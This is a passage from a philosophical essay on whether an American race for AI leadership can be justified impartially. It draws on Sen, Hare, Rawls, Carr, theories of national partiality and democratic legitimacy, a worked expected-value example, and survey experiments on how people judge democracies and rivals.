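The economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction in "Open and Closed Impartiality" (2002). With closed impartiality, the members of a fixed "focal group" judge fairly among themselves. With open impartiality, they must also consider how things look to people outside the group. Sen took the idea from Adam Smith, and Bréban and Gilardone (2020) trace Sen's claim to have built a theory of justice on Smith's impartial spectator.

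Two of the faults Sen found in closed impartiality matter here. The first, procedural parochialism, is that if everyone in the group shares a prejudice, being fair to one another won't expose it. Sen's example, borrowed from Smith, is that the ancient Greeks left unwanted newborn babies to die, and even Plato and Aristotle accepted the practice. The second, exclusionary neglect, is that the group may make decisions that change the lives of people outside it.

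Suppose officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands meet and agree that an American advantage in AI would deter aggression. The Dutch count for as much as the Americans, and the officials may all be perfectly fair to one another. But they all already trust Washington more than Beijing, and none of them would have to live with the American advantage from outside the alliance.

Anthropic does quote one outsider, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst. After Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners, the analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Anthropic presents the remark as a sign of how much the model matters, but it is also evidence about deterrence, which depends on what the rival believes. A government that thinks it is so far behind may become more cautious, or it may arm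 itself as fast as it can. Officials who never considered how the advantage looked from Beijing could easily expect only caution.

The Chinese government's claim to speak for humanity has the same fault, because its focal group consists of states and leaves out the people those states persecute.

Listening to outsiders can mislead a judge who mistakes a government for its people. The foreign ministry in Beijing can't report what Chinese citizens would say if they could speak safely, and the people with the most at stake may be the hardest to hear. Sen wanted outsiders heard mainly because they notice things insiders miss, which is different from giving them a vote. His approach provides no rule for weighing a loss in Kenya against a gain in Ohio, so two officials could listen to the same Kenyans and still disagree about whether to race.

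### Swapping the countries

The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued, most fully in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), that moral judgements are universalizable. Anyone who judges one situation has to judge every situation like it in the relevant respects the same way, whoever is involved. Hare imagined a man who has lent money to one neighbour and borrowed from another, in a place where creditors can send debtors to prison. If he says that he ought to imprison his debtor, he has to accept that his own creditor ought to imprison him. A proper name or "it's me" can't justify a different judgement, because neither describes a feature of the situation.

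In the country-swap test, a person asks whether she would still accept an argument if the countries' names were swapped and the facts stayed the same.

This test is easy to misuse, and careless use would make any unfavourable comparison of two countries look like prejudice. With only the name replaced, Anthropic's sentence would read that China's overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression. Most American advocates would reject that, but rejecting it doesn't make them biased, because one of the differences between China and the United States may justify treating them differently.

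To check whether her preference is impartial, an American advocate has to name the difference between the countries that she relies on, and then imagine it reversed. If the difference is regime type, she should imagine that China holds free elections and has independent courts, while a single party runs the United States and jails its critics. If she would then want China to have the overwhelming advantage in AI, her preference rests on regime type. If she would still hope that the United States wins and reforms later, part of her preference is loyalty.

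An advocate who gets this far has also turned the sentence into a claim that evidence can support or undermine. She now holds that an overwhelming advantage deters aggression when a democracy has it, and makes aggression more likely when an authoritarian state does. Because this is a general claim about how states behave, she can't defend it by describing China alone.

The test also applies to Chinese officials. The Chinese government objects to American chip controls because, it says, no country should obstruct another's technological development. But it has also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need. If its objection is a general principle, it counts against those restrictions too, unless Chinese officials can point to a difference other than which country's exports are restricted.

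A person can pass the test and still be partial. Someone who believes that every government should put its own people first will happily swap the names and agree that Chinese officials are right to race for China, just as American officials are right to race for America. Her principle is consistent, but it doesn't help a Kenyan decide which country to hope will win. Applying such loyalty evenly also doesn't settle whether it is permissible.

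An advocate can also cheat by choosing a description that fits only one country, such as "a republic that has landed people on the Moon". This avoids proper names, but nobody could explain why the Moon landings should matter. Hare worried about a different case, the fanatic. A Nazi might sincerely say that he too should die if he turned out to be Jewish, and we couldn't refute him by appealing to consistency alone. Likewise, a nationalist who would accept the domination of her own country by a strong enough foreign power would pass the country-swap test with a principle that most people find repellent.

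### Choosing without knowing one's nationality

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, race or talents, and so couldn't favour themselves. He called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance.

Sen classed Rawls's method as closed impartiality because Rawls treated the society as self-contained, so everyone behind the veil belonged to it. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) disputes that classification, arguing that Rawls's own theory leaves ample room for open impartiality. In 1979 the political theorist Charles Beitz proposed that, in a world where countries depend on one another, the veil should hide nationality too. When Rawls turned to international relations, he put representatives of whole peoples behind the veil. Because each people would have one representative,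 a small country's citizens would together count as much as a large country's, so anyone who wants every individual to count equally has to follow Beitz.

Imagine someone who will be born at random into today's world and has to decide whether she wants the United States to have an overwhelming advantage in AI. If America and its allies have about 1.2 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, she has roughly a 15 per cent chance of belonging to the bloc the advantage is meant to protect. Otherwise she will be Chinese, or she will live somewhere like Lagos or Lima and depend on how a government she can't vote for uses its power. She might still choose an American advantage if she thought a Chinese one or a contest between equals would be worse, but she would need reasons that she would still accept if she were born in Lagos.

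The thought experiment gives poor results if the veil hides too much. The person behind the veil mustn't know which country she will live in, but to make an informed judgement she needs to know how each government treats its critics and behaves abroad.

People behind the veil may also disagree about risk. The economist John Harsanyi thought that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose whatever made people best off on average. Rawls expected her to be more cautious and guard against ending up among the worst off. If racing offers large gains and a small chance of disaster, someone who reasons like Harsanyi might accept it while a more cautious person would refuse, even though neither knows her nationality.

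### When the strong speak for everyone

*The Twenty Years' Crisis*, which Carr published in September 1939, attacked writers and statesmen, mostly British and American, who believed that all nations shared the same basic interest in peace and open trade. Domsalla's study notes, *The Twenty Years’ Crisis Precis*, quote Carr's charge that such people "innocently and unconsciously" presented their own interest as a universal one to impose it on the rest of the world. Carr also wrote that privileged groups invoke this harmony of interests "in perfect sincerity" to justify their dominance.

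If Carr is right, asking whether an advocate means what she says is of little use. ChinAI's Jeffrey Ding, who describes himself as a former evangelical and sensitive to dogma, sees religious dogma in Anthropic's policy papers, including an infallible faith in unquestioned beliefs. He is accusing Anthropic of believing too firmly, which fits Carr's account better than an accusation of lying would.

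UnHerd charges first Britain at the height of its power, and then the United States, with confusing their own dominance with the good of all mankind. In an American case older than Carr's book, William McKinley's administration wanted the Philippines as a stepping stone to Asian markets, according to *Selling Empire*, and proclaimed that its policies benefited Filipinos as well as Americans by advancing freedom, Christian benevolence and prosperity. Many Filipinos wanted independence and fought the Americans for it.

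Carr argued that everyone claims to want peace, but some countries want to keep things as they are without fighting, and others want to change them without fighting. A country that is far ahead in AI benefits when nobody dares to challenge it by force. So when Anthropic describes the American advantage as a deterrent to aggression, it is describing something that is good for people in general but also preserves the American position. Beijing's rule against obstructing other countries' technology likewise suits a country that is behind.

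Carr's charge is easy to overuse, because almost any moral claim a powerful state makes will coincide with one of its interests. Rood (2025) recounts in *E. H. Carr and Alfred Zimmern* that Leonard Woolf and Susan Stebbing complained that Carr's word for his opponents, "utopian", could describe any political planning, including Hitler's. A critic who is sure that an opponent's principles are a disguise may also read them carelessly. Rood compared Carr's quotations from Zimmern, a leading writer on international relations, with the originals and found that Carr consistently misconstrued him.

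The suspicion led Carr himself far astray. His main recommendation was appeasement, and he gave Hitler the benefit of the doubt while judging Western statesmen harshly. Britain did have a selfish interest in resisting Germany, but doing so was also far better for most of the world. Someone who stopped at exposing Britain's interest would have missed that more important fact.

McQueen reports that in a 1948 review Hans Morgenthau, another founder of the realist school in international relations, accused Carr of lacking any "transcendent point of view" from which to appraise power. The underlying problem is that if every principle only reflects somebody's interest, nobody can say that one country's dominance would be worse than another's. Carr had seen part of this problem himself. Domsalla's notes include Carr's admission that consistent realism leaves no room for moral judgement, and by 1942,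 according to The National Interest's *E.H. Carr*, he had published his own plan for postwar Europe.

Carr also thought some kinds of dominance were better than others. He wrote that a new international order could rest only on dominance that others generally accepted as tolerant and unoppressive, or at least as preferable to any practicable alternative. He saw a case for British and American leadership on these grounds, since both countries had tried to win consent by means other than coercion. An advocate who wants to answer Carr can therefore point to people outside her own bloc who would accept its lead for their own reasons.

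### A worked example

A small calculation illustrates how far the two standards can diverge. The probabilities and benefits in it are invented. It counts only people now alive, although a catastrophe could also prevent later generations from existing.

In this example, the world has three groups: 1.2 billion people in the speaker's bloc, 1.4 billion in the rival country, and 5.6 billion everywhere else. Each person's future has a value, with 0 for a catastrophe such as losing control of AI and higher numbers for better futures. Under a democratic lead, the value is 90 for people in the speaker's bloc and 60 for everyone else. Under an authoritarian lead, it is 50 for people in the speaker's bloc and the rival country, and 55 for people elsewhere. A democratic lead is better for every group, but the speaker's bloc gains much more than the others.

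Let c be the chance of catastrophe, and let a be the chance of an authoritarian lead if there is no catastrophe. V_D is the value of a democratic lead to a given person and V_A the value of an authoritarian one. Then:

Expected value = (1 − c) × ((1 − a) × V_D + a × V_A)

Suppose that without racing, c is 5 per cent and a is 30 per cent, and that racing cuts a to 10 per cent but raises c to 12 per cent. For someone in the own bloc, the expected value is 0.95 × (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50), or 74.1, without racing and 0.88 × (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50), or about 75.7, with it, a gain of about 1.6 points. The same calculation gives a loss for everyone else.

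| | Own bloc | Rival's people | Everyone else | World average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (billions) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 8.2 in total |
| Value under a democratic lead | 90 | 60 | 60 | 64.4 |
| Value under an authoritarian lead | 50 | 50 | 55 | 53.4 |
| Expected value without racing | 74.10 | 54.15 | 55.58 | 58.04 |
| Expected value with racing | 75.68 | 51.92 | 52.36 | 55.70 |
| Change from racing | +1.6 | −2.2 | −3.2 | −2.3 |

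An official who judges by the own-bloc standard would race, and one who judges by the impartial standard would not. They can agree on every number in the table, and neither is mistaken about China or AI. A person choosing behind the veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being anyone alive, would also decide against racing if she went by the average, as Harsanyi recommended.

The groups fare so differently because racing exposes them all to the same added risk of catastrophe but benefits some much more than others. If there is no catastrophe, racing raises the chance of a democratic lead by 20 percentage points. For people in the democratic bloc, a democratic lead is worth 40 points more than an authoritarian one, so the higher chance of it is worth about 7 points after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. For people outside both blocs, a democratic lead is worth only 5 points more,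 so the higher chance of it is worth less than 1. Racing also raises everyone's chance of losing everything by 7 percentage points, which lowers their expected outcome by 4 to 5.5 points, depending on how much they had to lose.

Because the home bloc is small, people outside it lose about eleven points of value from racing for every point that people inside it gain. Even an official who weighted compatriots' interests ten times as heavily as foreigners' would decide not to race.

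The two standards also differ in how much added danger they would permit. With the other numbers unchanged, racing is no better than holding back by the own-bloc standard once c, the chance of catastrophe under racing, reaches about 13.8 per cent, which is 8.8 points more than without racing. By the impartial standard, c only has to reach about 8.3 per cent, which is 3.3 points more. If racing added 5 points of danger, American voters could rationally support it and the rest of the world could rationally object.

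With these values, an impartial judge would reject racing even if it removed every chance of an authoritarian lead. The world average would still fall by about 1.4 points, because the extra danger of catastrophe would remain. For one's own bloc, the case for racing depends heavily on how well it works. If the rival responded by speeding up, so that racing cut the chance of an authoritarian lead only to 20 per cent, the bloc would lose about 1.9 points and would have no reason to race either.

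Smith would have objected to adding up gains and losses like this. He held that a person must never injure another to benefit himself, even if the benefit is much larger than the injury, just as a poor man may not steal from a rich one. In Part VI of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he adds that the impartial spectator accepts only one justification for hurting a neighbour, which is resentment of an injustice attempted or committed. The 5.6 billion people outside both blocs have done no injustice to one's own bloc, so on Smith's view they could complain about the added danger even if the world average went up.

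The result changes if an authoritarian lead is much worse than the example assumed. Suppose it is worth only 20 to everybody, perhaps because the leading state imposes a harsh dictatorship on the whole world. Racing now benefits the home bloc by about 7.5 points and the world by about 4.2, and every group gains. The home bloc would accept about 16 extra points of danger and the world about 14, so the two standards nearly agree. An impartial judge would support racing for much the same reason as an American official.

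For the world as a whole, racing becomes worthwhile once the average value of an authoritarian lead falls below about 41.5, compared with 53.4 in the original example. The number of people harmed also matters. Suppose an authoritarian lead is terrible for the rival's own citizens, with a value of 20 to each of them, while the other groups keep their original values. Those citizens would gain about 3.7 points from racing, but people elsewhere would still lose, and the world average would fall by about 1.3 points. On these numbers, repression inside the rival country isn't enough to justify the danger to everyone else.

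Carelessness in the leading country would endanger everyone, which could be enough to favour racing. The example assumes that a catastrophe is equally likely whoever leads. If an authoritarian lead added a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, its average value would drop from 53.4 to about 40, and racing would be slightly better for the world. An impartial case for racing therefore depends on how bad an authoritarian lead would be for people everywhere, including the two-thirds of humanity who live in neither bloc.

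## Whether loyalty or democratic legitimacy can justify racing

An advocate of racing can stop claiming to be impartial. She can say that a government exists to serve its own citizens, and that American officials should therefore race if racing is good for Americans, even if everyone else ends up worse off. But she then has to explain why loyalty permits a government to endanger foreigners.

In *The trouble with patriotism*, Sardoč and Keller say the main dispute about patriotism is whether a patriot can also accept that all humans are morally equal. Defenders of national partiality usually think she can. A mother can favour her son without believing he is worth more than other boys, and an American may have special reasons to help Americans even though a Kenyan's life is worth just as much.

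### Why compatriots might come first

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (1988) explains this favouritism as a division of labour. If everyone on a crowded beach dives in to save a drowning swimmer, they will get in one another's way and more people may drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty to the swimmer is only the general duty to save drowning people, assigned to one person. Goodin thinks national borders assign duties in the same way. The American government looks after Americans and the Kenyan government looks after Kenyans because one responsible government protects people better than all governments at once would.

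This arrangement depends on everyone having a capable protector, much as an adversarial trial is fair only if both sides have lawyers. Goodin argues that when a state can't or won't protect someone, all states share responsibility for her, and none may press its own citizens' claims hard at her expense. He concluded that in the world of 1988, putting compatriots first was often wrong. Kenya's government can't inspect an American lab or stop a dangerous training run, so on Goodin's view the US government may not tell a Kenyan to take her worries about AI to her own government. His view also gives Americans some responsibility for a Chinese dissident, who needs protection from her own state.

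In *The Limits of National Partiality*, Jeff McMahan thinks efficiency explains only a small part of why special relationships matter. Parents don't believe they look after their own children merely because this distributes childcare efficiently. He bases duties to compatriots on fair play and gratitude. People who benefit from others' cooperation owe something in return, and a nation gives its members a language, institutions and much else that earlier generations built.

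Thomas Hurka argues in *The justification of national partiality* that a shared history of doing good can justify partiality. Old friends have reason to favour each other because of what they have done together, and compatriots who have built courts or a health service together have a weaker reason of the same kind. David Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that people may give compatriots some priority because national ties are valuable in themselves and help people to govern themselves and achieve social justice. But they have to balance this priority against duties to deal fairly with foreigners and to respect their human rights, which includes not harming them.

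Gratitude, fair play and shared history concern what compatriots have done for one another. They can explain why an American owes more help to a stranger in Ohio than to one in Nairobi. But the stranger in Nairobi took no part in those exchanges, so what Americans owe one another does not entitle them to put her safety at risk.

National ties may also justify favouring compatriots in fewer matters than advocates assume. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* gives the example of someone who has reason to promote a colleague's interests at their shared workplace, but loses that reason when the colleague takes a similar job elsewhere. If ties between compatriots have similar limits, a shared pension system might justify favouring compatriots in decisions about pensions without doing much to justify favouring them in a contest for military power.

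Alasdair MacIntyre defended a more demanding loyalty in a lecture, *Is Patriotism a Virtue* (1984). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009), he holds that people learn morality only through the life of a particular community and would probably lose their moral standards if they were cut off from it. He therefore considers patriotism a central virtue and thinks a patriot must treat some of her country's large interests as beyond question. He accepts that she may sometimes have to support a national enterprise whose success "would not be in the best interests of mankind".

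Of these positions, only MacIntyre's comes close to permitting a race that is bad for the world, and it would permit China to race as well. Stephen Nathanson objected that even if people learn morality from a community, that community might be a family, a town or a religion, so their first loyalty need not be to a country. MacIntyre describes the object of loyalty as "the nation conceived as a project", which leaves a patriot free to oppose her government. On MacIntyre's view, then, an American who thinks her country stands for government by consent could oppose a race that exposes foreigners to dangers they never consented to.

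Cosmopolitans object to giving nationality this much weight. In her 1994 essay "Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism", Martha Nussbaum argued that a person's first allegiance should be to all human beings, since birthplace is an accident. She allowed people to give extra attention to those near them because that is usually a sensible way to do good, and in later work she made more room for patriotism. Her reasoning could justify spending American taxes on American schools, but not gambling with Kenyan lives unless Kenyans also had good reason to accept the gamble.

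### Helping compatriots and endangering foreigners

Philosophers often treat partiality as a question of whom to help. *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* describes the standard puzzle, in which someone with scarce resources has to choose between a person close to her and a needier stranger. Racing in AI might kill foreigners, not just leave them without help.

McMahan thinks partiality has the most scope when people hand out benefits, less when they prevent harm, and least when they cause it. A parent may buy her child an expensive present even if the money would do more good for poorer children. If she can't save everyone, she may save her own child rather than two strangers. But she may not kill another child to get organs for her own two, even if they will die without them. McMahan expects the limits to be stricter for compatriots, whose ties are weaker than a family's.

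By the same reasoning, a government could give its own hospitals a new medical model first and protect its own power stations from hackers before anyone else's. A government that risked a catastrophe for foreigners in order to stay ahead would be closer to the parent who takes the organs. The comparison isn't exact, because that parent uses another child's death to save her own children, whereas a racing government would harm Kenyans only as a side effect and might never harm them at all.

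The duty not to harm usually limits partiality more than the duty to help does. A government can't help everyone, so it has to choose, and its ties to its citizens are a reasonable basis for choosing. But it can refrain from poisoning anyone, so it doesn't have to choose whom to spare. Also, if Americans don't help a Kenyan, she is usually no worse off than if Americans didn't exist, but if they harm her, she loses something that was hers.

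Goodin goes further and argues that the law often requires states to be more careful with foreigners than with citizens. A government may dam a river to the disadvantage of its own citizens downstream, or allow factory fumes to harm them, but it may not do the same to people across the border. American law capped the liability of nuclear reactor operators at $560 million. If the Fermi reactor in Detroit had partly melted down and polluted Canada, Goodin argues, international law would not have recognised the cap on Canadians' claims. Americans might accept the cap because they generally benefit from living under American law, but Canadians don't live under it. Similarly, American voters might accept some danger from AI for themselves without having any right to accept it for Canadians.

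Cato Unbound's *In Defense of a Reasonable Patriotism* (2008) asks why people admire parents who die for their children if it is irrational for citizens to die for their country. This is a fair defence of self-sacrifice, such as a soldier volunteering for danger, but a government that races to lead in AI also accepts danger on behalf of people who never volunteered.

An advocate of racing can point out that everyone exposes others to some risk. Aircraft sometimes crash into houses, and airlines don't ask permission from everyone under a flight path. People tolerate this partly because the danger to each of them is tiny. In the worked example above, racing raised the chance of catastrophe by 7 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that increase would mean an expected 490 million deaths among the 7 billion people outside the speaker's bloc. Even an added chance of one in a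 thousand would mean 7 million. Airlines can also compensate people whose houses they destroy, which would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

How much harm racing must prevent to be justified also depends on whether causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If a democracy holds back and an authoritarian state then oppresses Kenyans, the democracy has failed to prevent a harm caused by another state. If it races and loses control of its AI, it has caused the harm itself. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse would want racing to prevent considerably more harm than it risks causing, while someone who only adds up outcomes would accept racing if it made the overall outcome any better.

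Advocates can reply that racing is self-defence. A state has a duty to protect its citizens from attack, and most people accept that defence can justify endangering bystanders. A country may shoot down an incoming missile, for example, even if debris might fall on a neighbour. Similarly, under the law that Goodin describes, a government may requisition a foreign ship in its waters only in an extreme emergency. Americans could claim a similar exception if a Chinese lead really threatened them with conquest.

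On the usual view, however, defence has to be necessary and proportionate. Racing isn't necessary if chip limits or an agreed slowdown would reduce the threat with less danger to others. It isn't clearly proportionate either, since protecting one country's independence might justify some harm from falling debris but hardly a serious chance of killing everyone. The advocate would also have to show that China is likely to attack, because building a capable AI is not an attack. If it were, China could call its own race self-defence against the United States, which is ahead.

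The reply is more persuasive if a Chinese lead would also threaten people in third countries. Kenyans might then accept the danger of an American race for the sake of their own protection, just as the neighbour might welcome the interception of a missile that could also hit it. But an advocate who argues this way relies on what is good for Kenyans, so she has returned to the impartial argument.

### Keller's charge of bad faith

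An openly partial advocate still needs to know what a Chinese or American lead would be like, and loyalty may affect what she believes about that. In *Against patriotism*, Simon Keller (2009) gives the example of watching an umpire make a controversial decision against his football team, Geelong. Keller quickly concludes that the decision was wrong, even though he is in the stands and the umpire is much closer to the play.

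According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keller argues that a patriot explains her loyalty by her country's merits, such as its freedom, but wouldn't transfer that loyalty to a neighbouring country that turned out to be freer. She is loyal because the country is hers. Since she also needs the country to deserve her loyalty, she has a motive to think well of it whatever the evidence shows. She can't admit this motive and remain a patriot, so she hides it from herself. Keller calls this self-deception "bad faith" and considers it a strong reason to count patriotism as a vice.

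An American who says she wants the United States to lead in AI because it is a democracy may believe that she compared the two systems and then formed a preference, when in fact the preference came first and influenced the comparison. The country-swap test may not expose this, because it holds fixed the facts as she believes them. If loyalty has led her to overestimate how well American courts restrain American spies, she will carry that mistake into the swap and pass the test. A Chinese official who believes that his country has never tried to dominate others could pass in the same way.

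McMahan raises a related difficulty for people who base loyalty on national virtues. Americans may admire American qualities only because their culture taught them to, in which case their admiration is poor evidence that the qualities are admirable. If the qualities really are admirable, foreigners have the same reason to favour the people who have them. An advocate who says American institutions deserve to lead should therefore expect well-informed Kenyans to agree with her.

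A patriot can escape Keller's charge by saying that this is her country and she needs no further reason to care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts this as patriotism, though not of a virtuous kind. This answer leaves her free to judge her country's faults coolly, but it gives foreigners no reason to share her hopes.

Callan (2011), in *Patriotism Without Bad Faith*, answers that a patriot can love a people rather than a state. He describes Zarah Ghahramani, an Iranian student tortured in Tehran's Evin prison, who consoled herself that if she survived she would still have Iran, meaning the humane and tolerant country she hoped for. Callan argues that her love needs no flattering beliefs about Iran's record, because the lives of the Iranian people matter whatever their government has done. An American could care about Americans in the same way without believing that the US government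 would use a lead in AI well. But the argument for a democratic lead depends on that belief, so the American would need separate evidence for it. A Chinese patriot of this kind could want the best for the Chinese people and dread a Communist Party lead in AI.

Costa (2011), in *The Fragility of Patriotism*, doubts that anyone can separate a people from its government so neatly, since unjust governments often have many citizens' active support. She answers Keller with another of Callan's examples. The poet Anthony Hecht, an American infantryman in the Second World War, saw machine-gunners in his company kill a group of German women and children carrying white flags, and he lost all his patriotism that morning. Costa concludes that some patriots do give up their beliefs when the evidence is strong enough. She adds that people normally interpret awkward evidence in light of their existing beliefs,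 even in science, and that this becomes bad faith only when it prevents almost any revision.

One way to apply Costa's standard is to ask an advocate what would persuade her that an American lead had become bad for the world. If she names something, such as a president cancelling elections or American agencies using AI to crush dissent in allied countries, then facts could change her view. If she can't think of anything, Keller's diagnosis probably fits her.

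*Introduction to Special Issue* (Wilkinson and Trott, 2026) summarises Anna Brinkerhoff's gentler account of how patriots should think, on which they should pay attention to their country's good features but need not hold inflated beliefs about it. This avoids self-deception, but selective attention can also mislead people. An official who thinks constantly about what Chinese police could do with AI might believe nothing false, yet never ask what an American agency could do with it. Experiments can measure how far loyalty distorts people's judgement in practice.

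### Whether democratic authority extends to foreigners

Another defence of racing appeals to legitimacy. It holds that a democratic government may make dangerous choices about AI because its citizens have authorised it to decide, while China's rulers have no such authority. That difference is important, but an election in which only Americans vote can give American officials authority only from Americans, so Kenyans, for example, have authorised neither government.

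Even within the United States, elections confer authority only over decisions that elected officials control. If a company's executives decide how fast to train the next model and voters have no practical way to stop them, the decision isn't democratic just because the company is based in a democracy.

Many theorists of democracy accept some version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin defended a demanding version in a 2007 essay, "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives". He began by pointing out that a vote can't settle who belongs to the electorate, because holding the vote requires an electorate. Countries usually rely on territory or nationality, which Goodin thought made sense only as rough guides to whose interests are linked.

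Working out who is affected by a decision is difficult because the answer can depend on the outcome. Suppose Americans vote against building a dangerous machine. The machine never endangers Kenyans, so they seem to have had no right to vote, though they would have had one if the vote had gone the other way. Goodin concluded that the electorate has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Because almost any decision might affect almost anyone, he argued that the principle supports giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Where that is impractical, international rules could limit what states do to outsiders or make states compensate them.

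Critics find this far too broad. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer will affect all of them greatly, but they have no right to vote on whom she marries. Some theorists would give a say only to people subject to a state's laws or coercion. Miller has argued that democracy depends on people trusting one another enough to deliberate together, which would be hard to achieve in a global electorate.

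These objections are weaker when the decision is whether to risk an AI catastrophe. A Kenyan has a right not to be killed, whereas Nozick's suitors have no right to marry the woman. A much narrower principle, giving a say to people whose lives a decision endangers, would include the Kenyan without giving her a vote on American school budgets. Even a test based on coercion would include some foreigners, since American chip controls restrict what companies outside the United States may sell to China.

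Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Americans usually have far more at stake in American policy than Kenyans do, so on this proposal they should have far more power over it. But if AI might kill everyone, Kenyans stand to lose their lives just as Americans do, so Americans have no stronger claim to decide how much of that danger is acceptable.

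A worldwide vote on AI is not available, and the nearest substitute, the United Nations General Assembly, would represent people badly. Each government has one vote there, so the Chinese Communist Party would vote on behalf of 1.4 billion people who never chose it. Equal votes for states therefore don't satisfy the all-affected principle, and the Chinese government has even less authority than the American one to accept these dangers for anybody.

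A democracy could still give outsiders some say by letting experts from third countries test its most capable models and by agreeing with their governments on how much danger any lab may create. The all-affected principle doesn't rule out racing altogether. If most people in third countries understood the danger and still wanted the democracies to race, their agreement would give an American government some of the authority it can't get from American voters.

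## Experiments on how people judge their own country and its rivals

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tried a simple form of the country-swap test on American university students. The students responded to statements about similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union. Oskamp reported in 1965 that they judged an action more favourably when it was American.

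Loyalty may have influenced these students' answers, but they may also have had reasons for judging the two countries differently. A student who accepted an American missile base and objected to a Soviet one might have believed that the Soviet government was more likely to start a war. Oskamp's statements kept the action the same but left the students to infer the motives.

One way to tell whether a judgement comes from loyalty or from reasons is to ask people with a different loyalty. In *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992), Eagles and Tobin gave matching questionnaires to American and French-Canadian students, combining Oskamp's statements that still applied with several new ones. Both groups showed the double standard, but it was stronger among the Americans. The students' gender, education and party made little difference.

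American patriotism can't explain why the Canadians favoured the United States. But Canada was an American ally, so the Canadians may have been favouring the leader of their own bloc. Students in a non-aligned country such as India would have been a better comparison group. The Americans favoured the United States more than the Canadians did, and that difference is the most likely sign of national loyalty. Without it, the Americans would still have preferred American actions, but less strongly.

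### What people infer from the word "democracy"

The Cold War studies can't show whether people care about regime type, because the United States was a democracy, the leader of a bloc and the American students' own country all at once. Political scientists have since separated these features in experiments with invented countries.

*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) reports an experiment run within opinion polls in the United States and Britain. Respondents read about an unnamed country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and said whether they would support a military strike to stop it. The descriptions varied in whether the country was a democracy and in its alliances and trade. People were substantially less willing to attack a democracy than an otherwise identical autocracy, mainly because they found it less threatening and thought it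 more wrong to attack. They didn't expect attacking a democracy to cost more or to be more likely to fail.

So people seem to respond to regime type even when they know whether the country is an ally. But it is hard to change one fact about an imaginary country without changing what people assume about its other features. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, tested this with 3,080 Americans. They used the same nuclear scenario, then asked respondents to guess what the country had been like ten years earlier.

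In the simplest version, people who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to guess that it was rich, white and Christian. They were also more likely to think it was allied with the United States, traded with it and had held joint military exercises with it. Asking people to treat the scenario as abstract didn't reduce these differences. Stating some facts, such as whether the country was an ally, reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but people still guessed about the others.

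To an American, then, "democracy" can partly mean "one of us". An American who agrees that democracies should lead in AI may be picturing a rich ally, and might feel less sure if the leader were Indonesia. Some of her agreement may be support for her own bloc rather than a judgement about regime type.

Dafoe and colleagues also prevented most of this guessing with another version of their story, in which an army officer shot the president of a fragile democracy. Some respondents read that the bullet hit his head, he died and the military took over, while others read that it hit his shoulder and democracy survived. Since luck decided the outcome, people had little reason to base guesses about the country's wealth, religion or alliances on its regime. The two groups' guesses became much more alike, yet respondents were still less willing to attack the democracy, by a slightly larger margin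 than before. People do infer that a democracy is an ally, but that isn't the only reason they favour democracies.

There is a similar dispute about race. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy, in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that Americans hesitate to attack democracies largely because they assume that democracies are white. In reply, Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, divide the effect of the word into two parts:

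Total effect = α × β + γ

Here α is how much the word "democracy" raises the belief that a country is mostly white, β is how much that belief changes support for an attack, and γ is the effect of democracy on support by every other route. In Dafoe and colleagues' data, about 16 per cent of respondents thought a democracy was probably majority white, compared with 6 per cent for a non-democracy, so α is about 0.1. Even if believing that a country was white cut support for attacking it by 20 percentage points, democracy would reduce support by only 2 points through that belief.

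Rathbun and colleagues had also run experiments that stated the population's race. Tomz and Weeks reanalysed the main one and found that people were still less willing to attack a democracy, while race made no significant difference. In a larger second survey, the effect of democracy looked weaker when the country was non-white, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Race may therefore play some part, though probably not the main one.

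### Chinese respondents, rivals and allies

If Americans spare democracies only out of fellow feeling, people in an authoritarian state should show no such preference. Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran the nuclear experiment in China. Of their respondents, 32.9 per cent favoured Chinese participation in a strike when the target was a democracy and 38.8 per cent when it was not. An alliance with China mattered about as much, with 33.3 per cent in favour of striking an ally and 38.5 per cent in favour of striking a non-ally. Respondents were less willing to strike democracies both when the target was an ally (a gap of 5.1 points) and when it was not (6.8 points).

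This is some evidence that the preference doesn't depend on living in the democratic bloc. However, the Chinese government describes its own system as a democracy, so some respondents may have thought a democracy resembled China, though an American would not. Bell and Quek looked separately at people likely to have a Western idea of democracy, such as those who spoke a foreign language. They found similar or smaller gaps and concluded that different ideas of democracy didn't drive the result. But a smaller gap in these groups is what we would expect if respondents were sparing countries they thought resembled China. The gap was only 1.2 points among those who had been abroad in the past year, which could be chance but leaves the question open.

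*Public Opinion, Rivalry, and the Democratic Peace*, by Kim, Kim and Kwak, found that people in South Korea were reluctant to use force against a democracy that was not a rival, but less reluctant if it was one. Americans who say they object only to China's form of government might likewise still worry about a democratic China.

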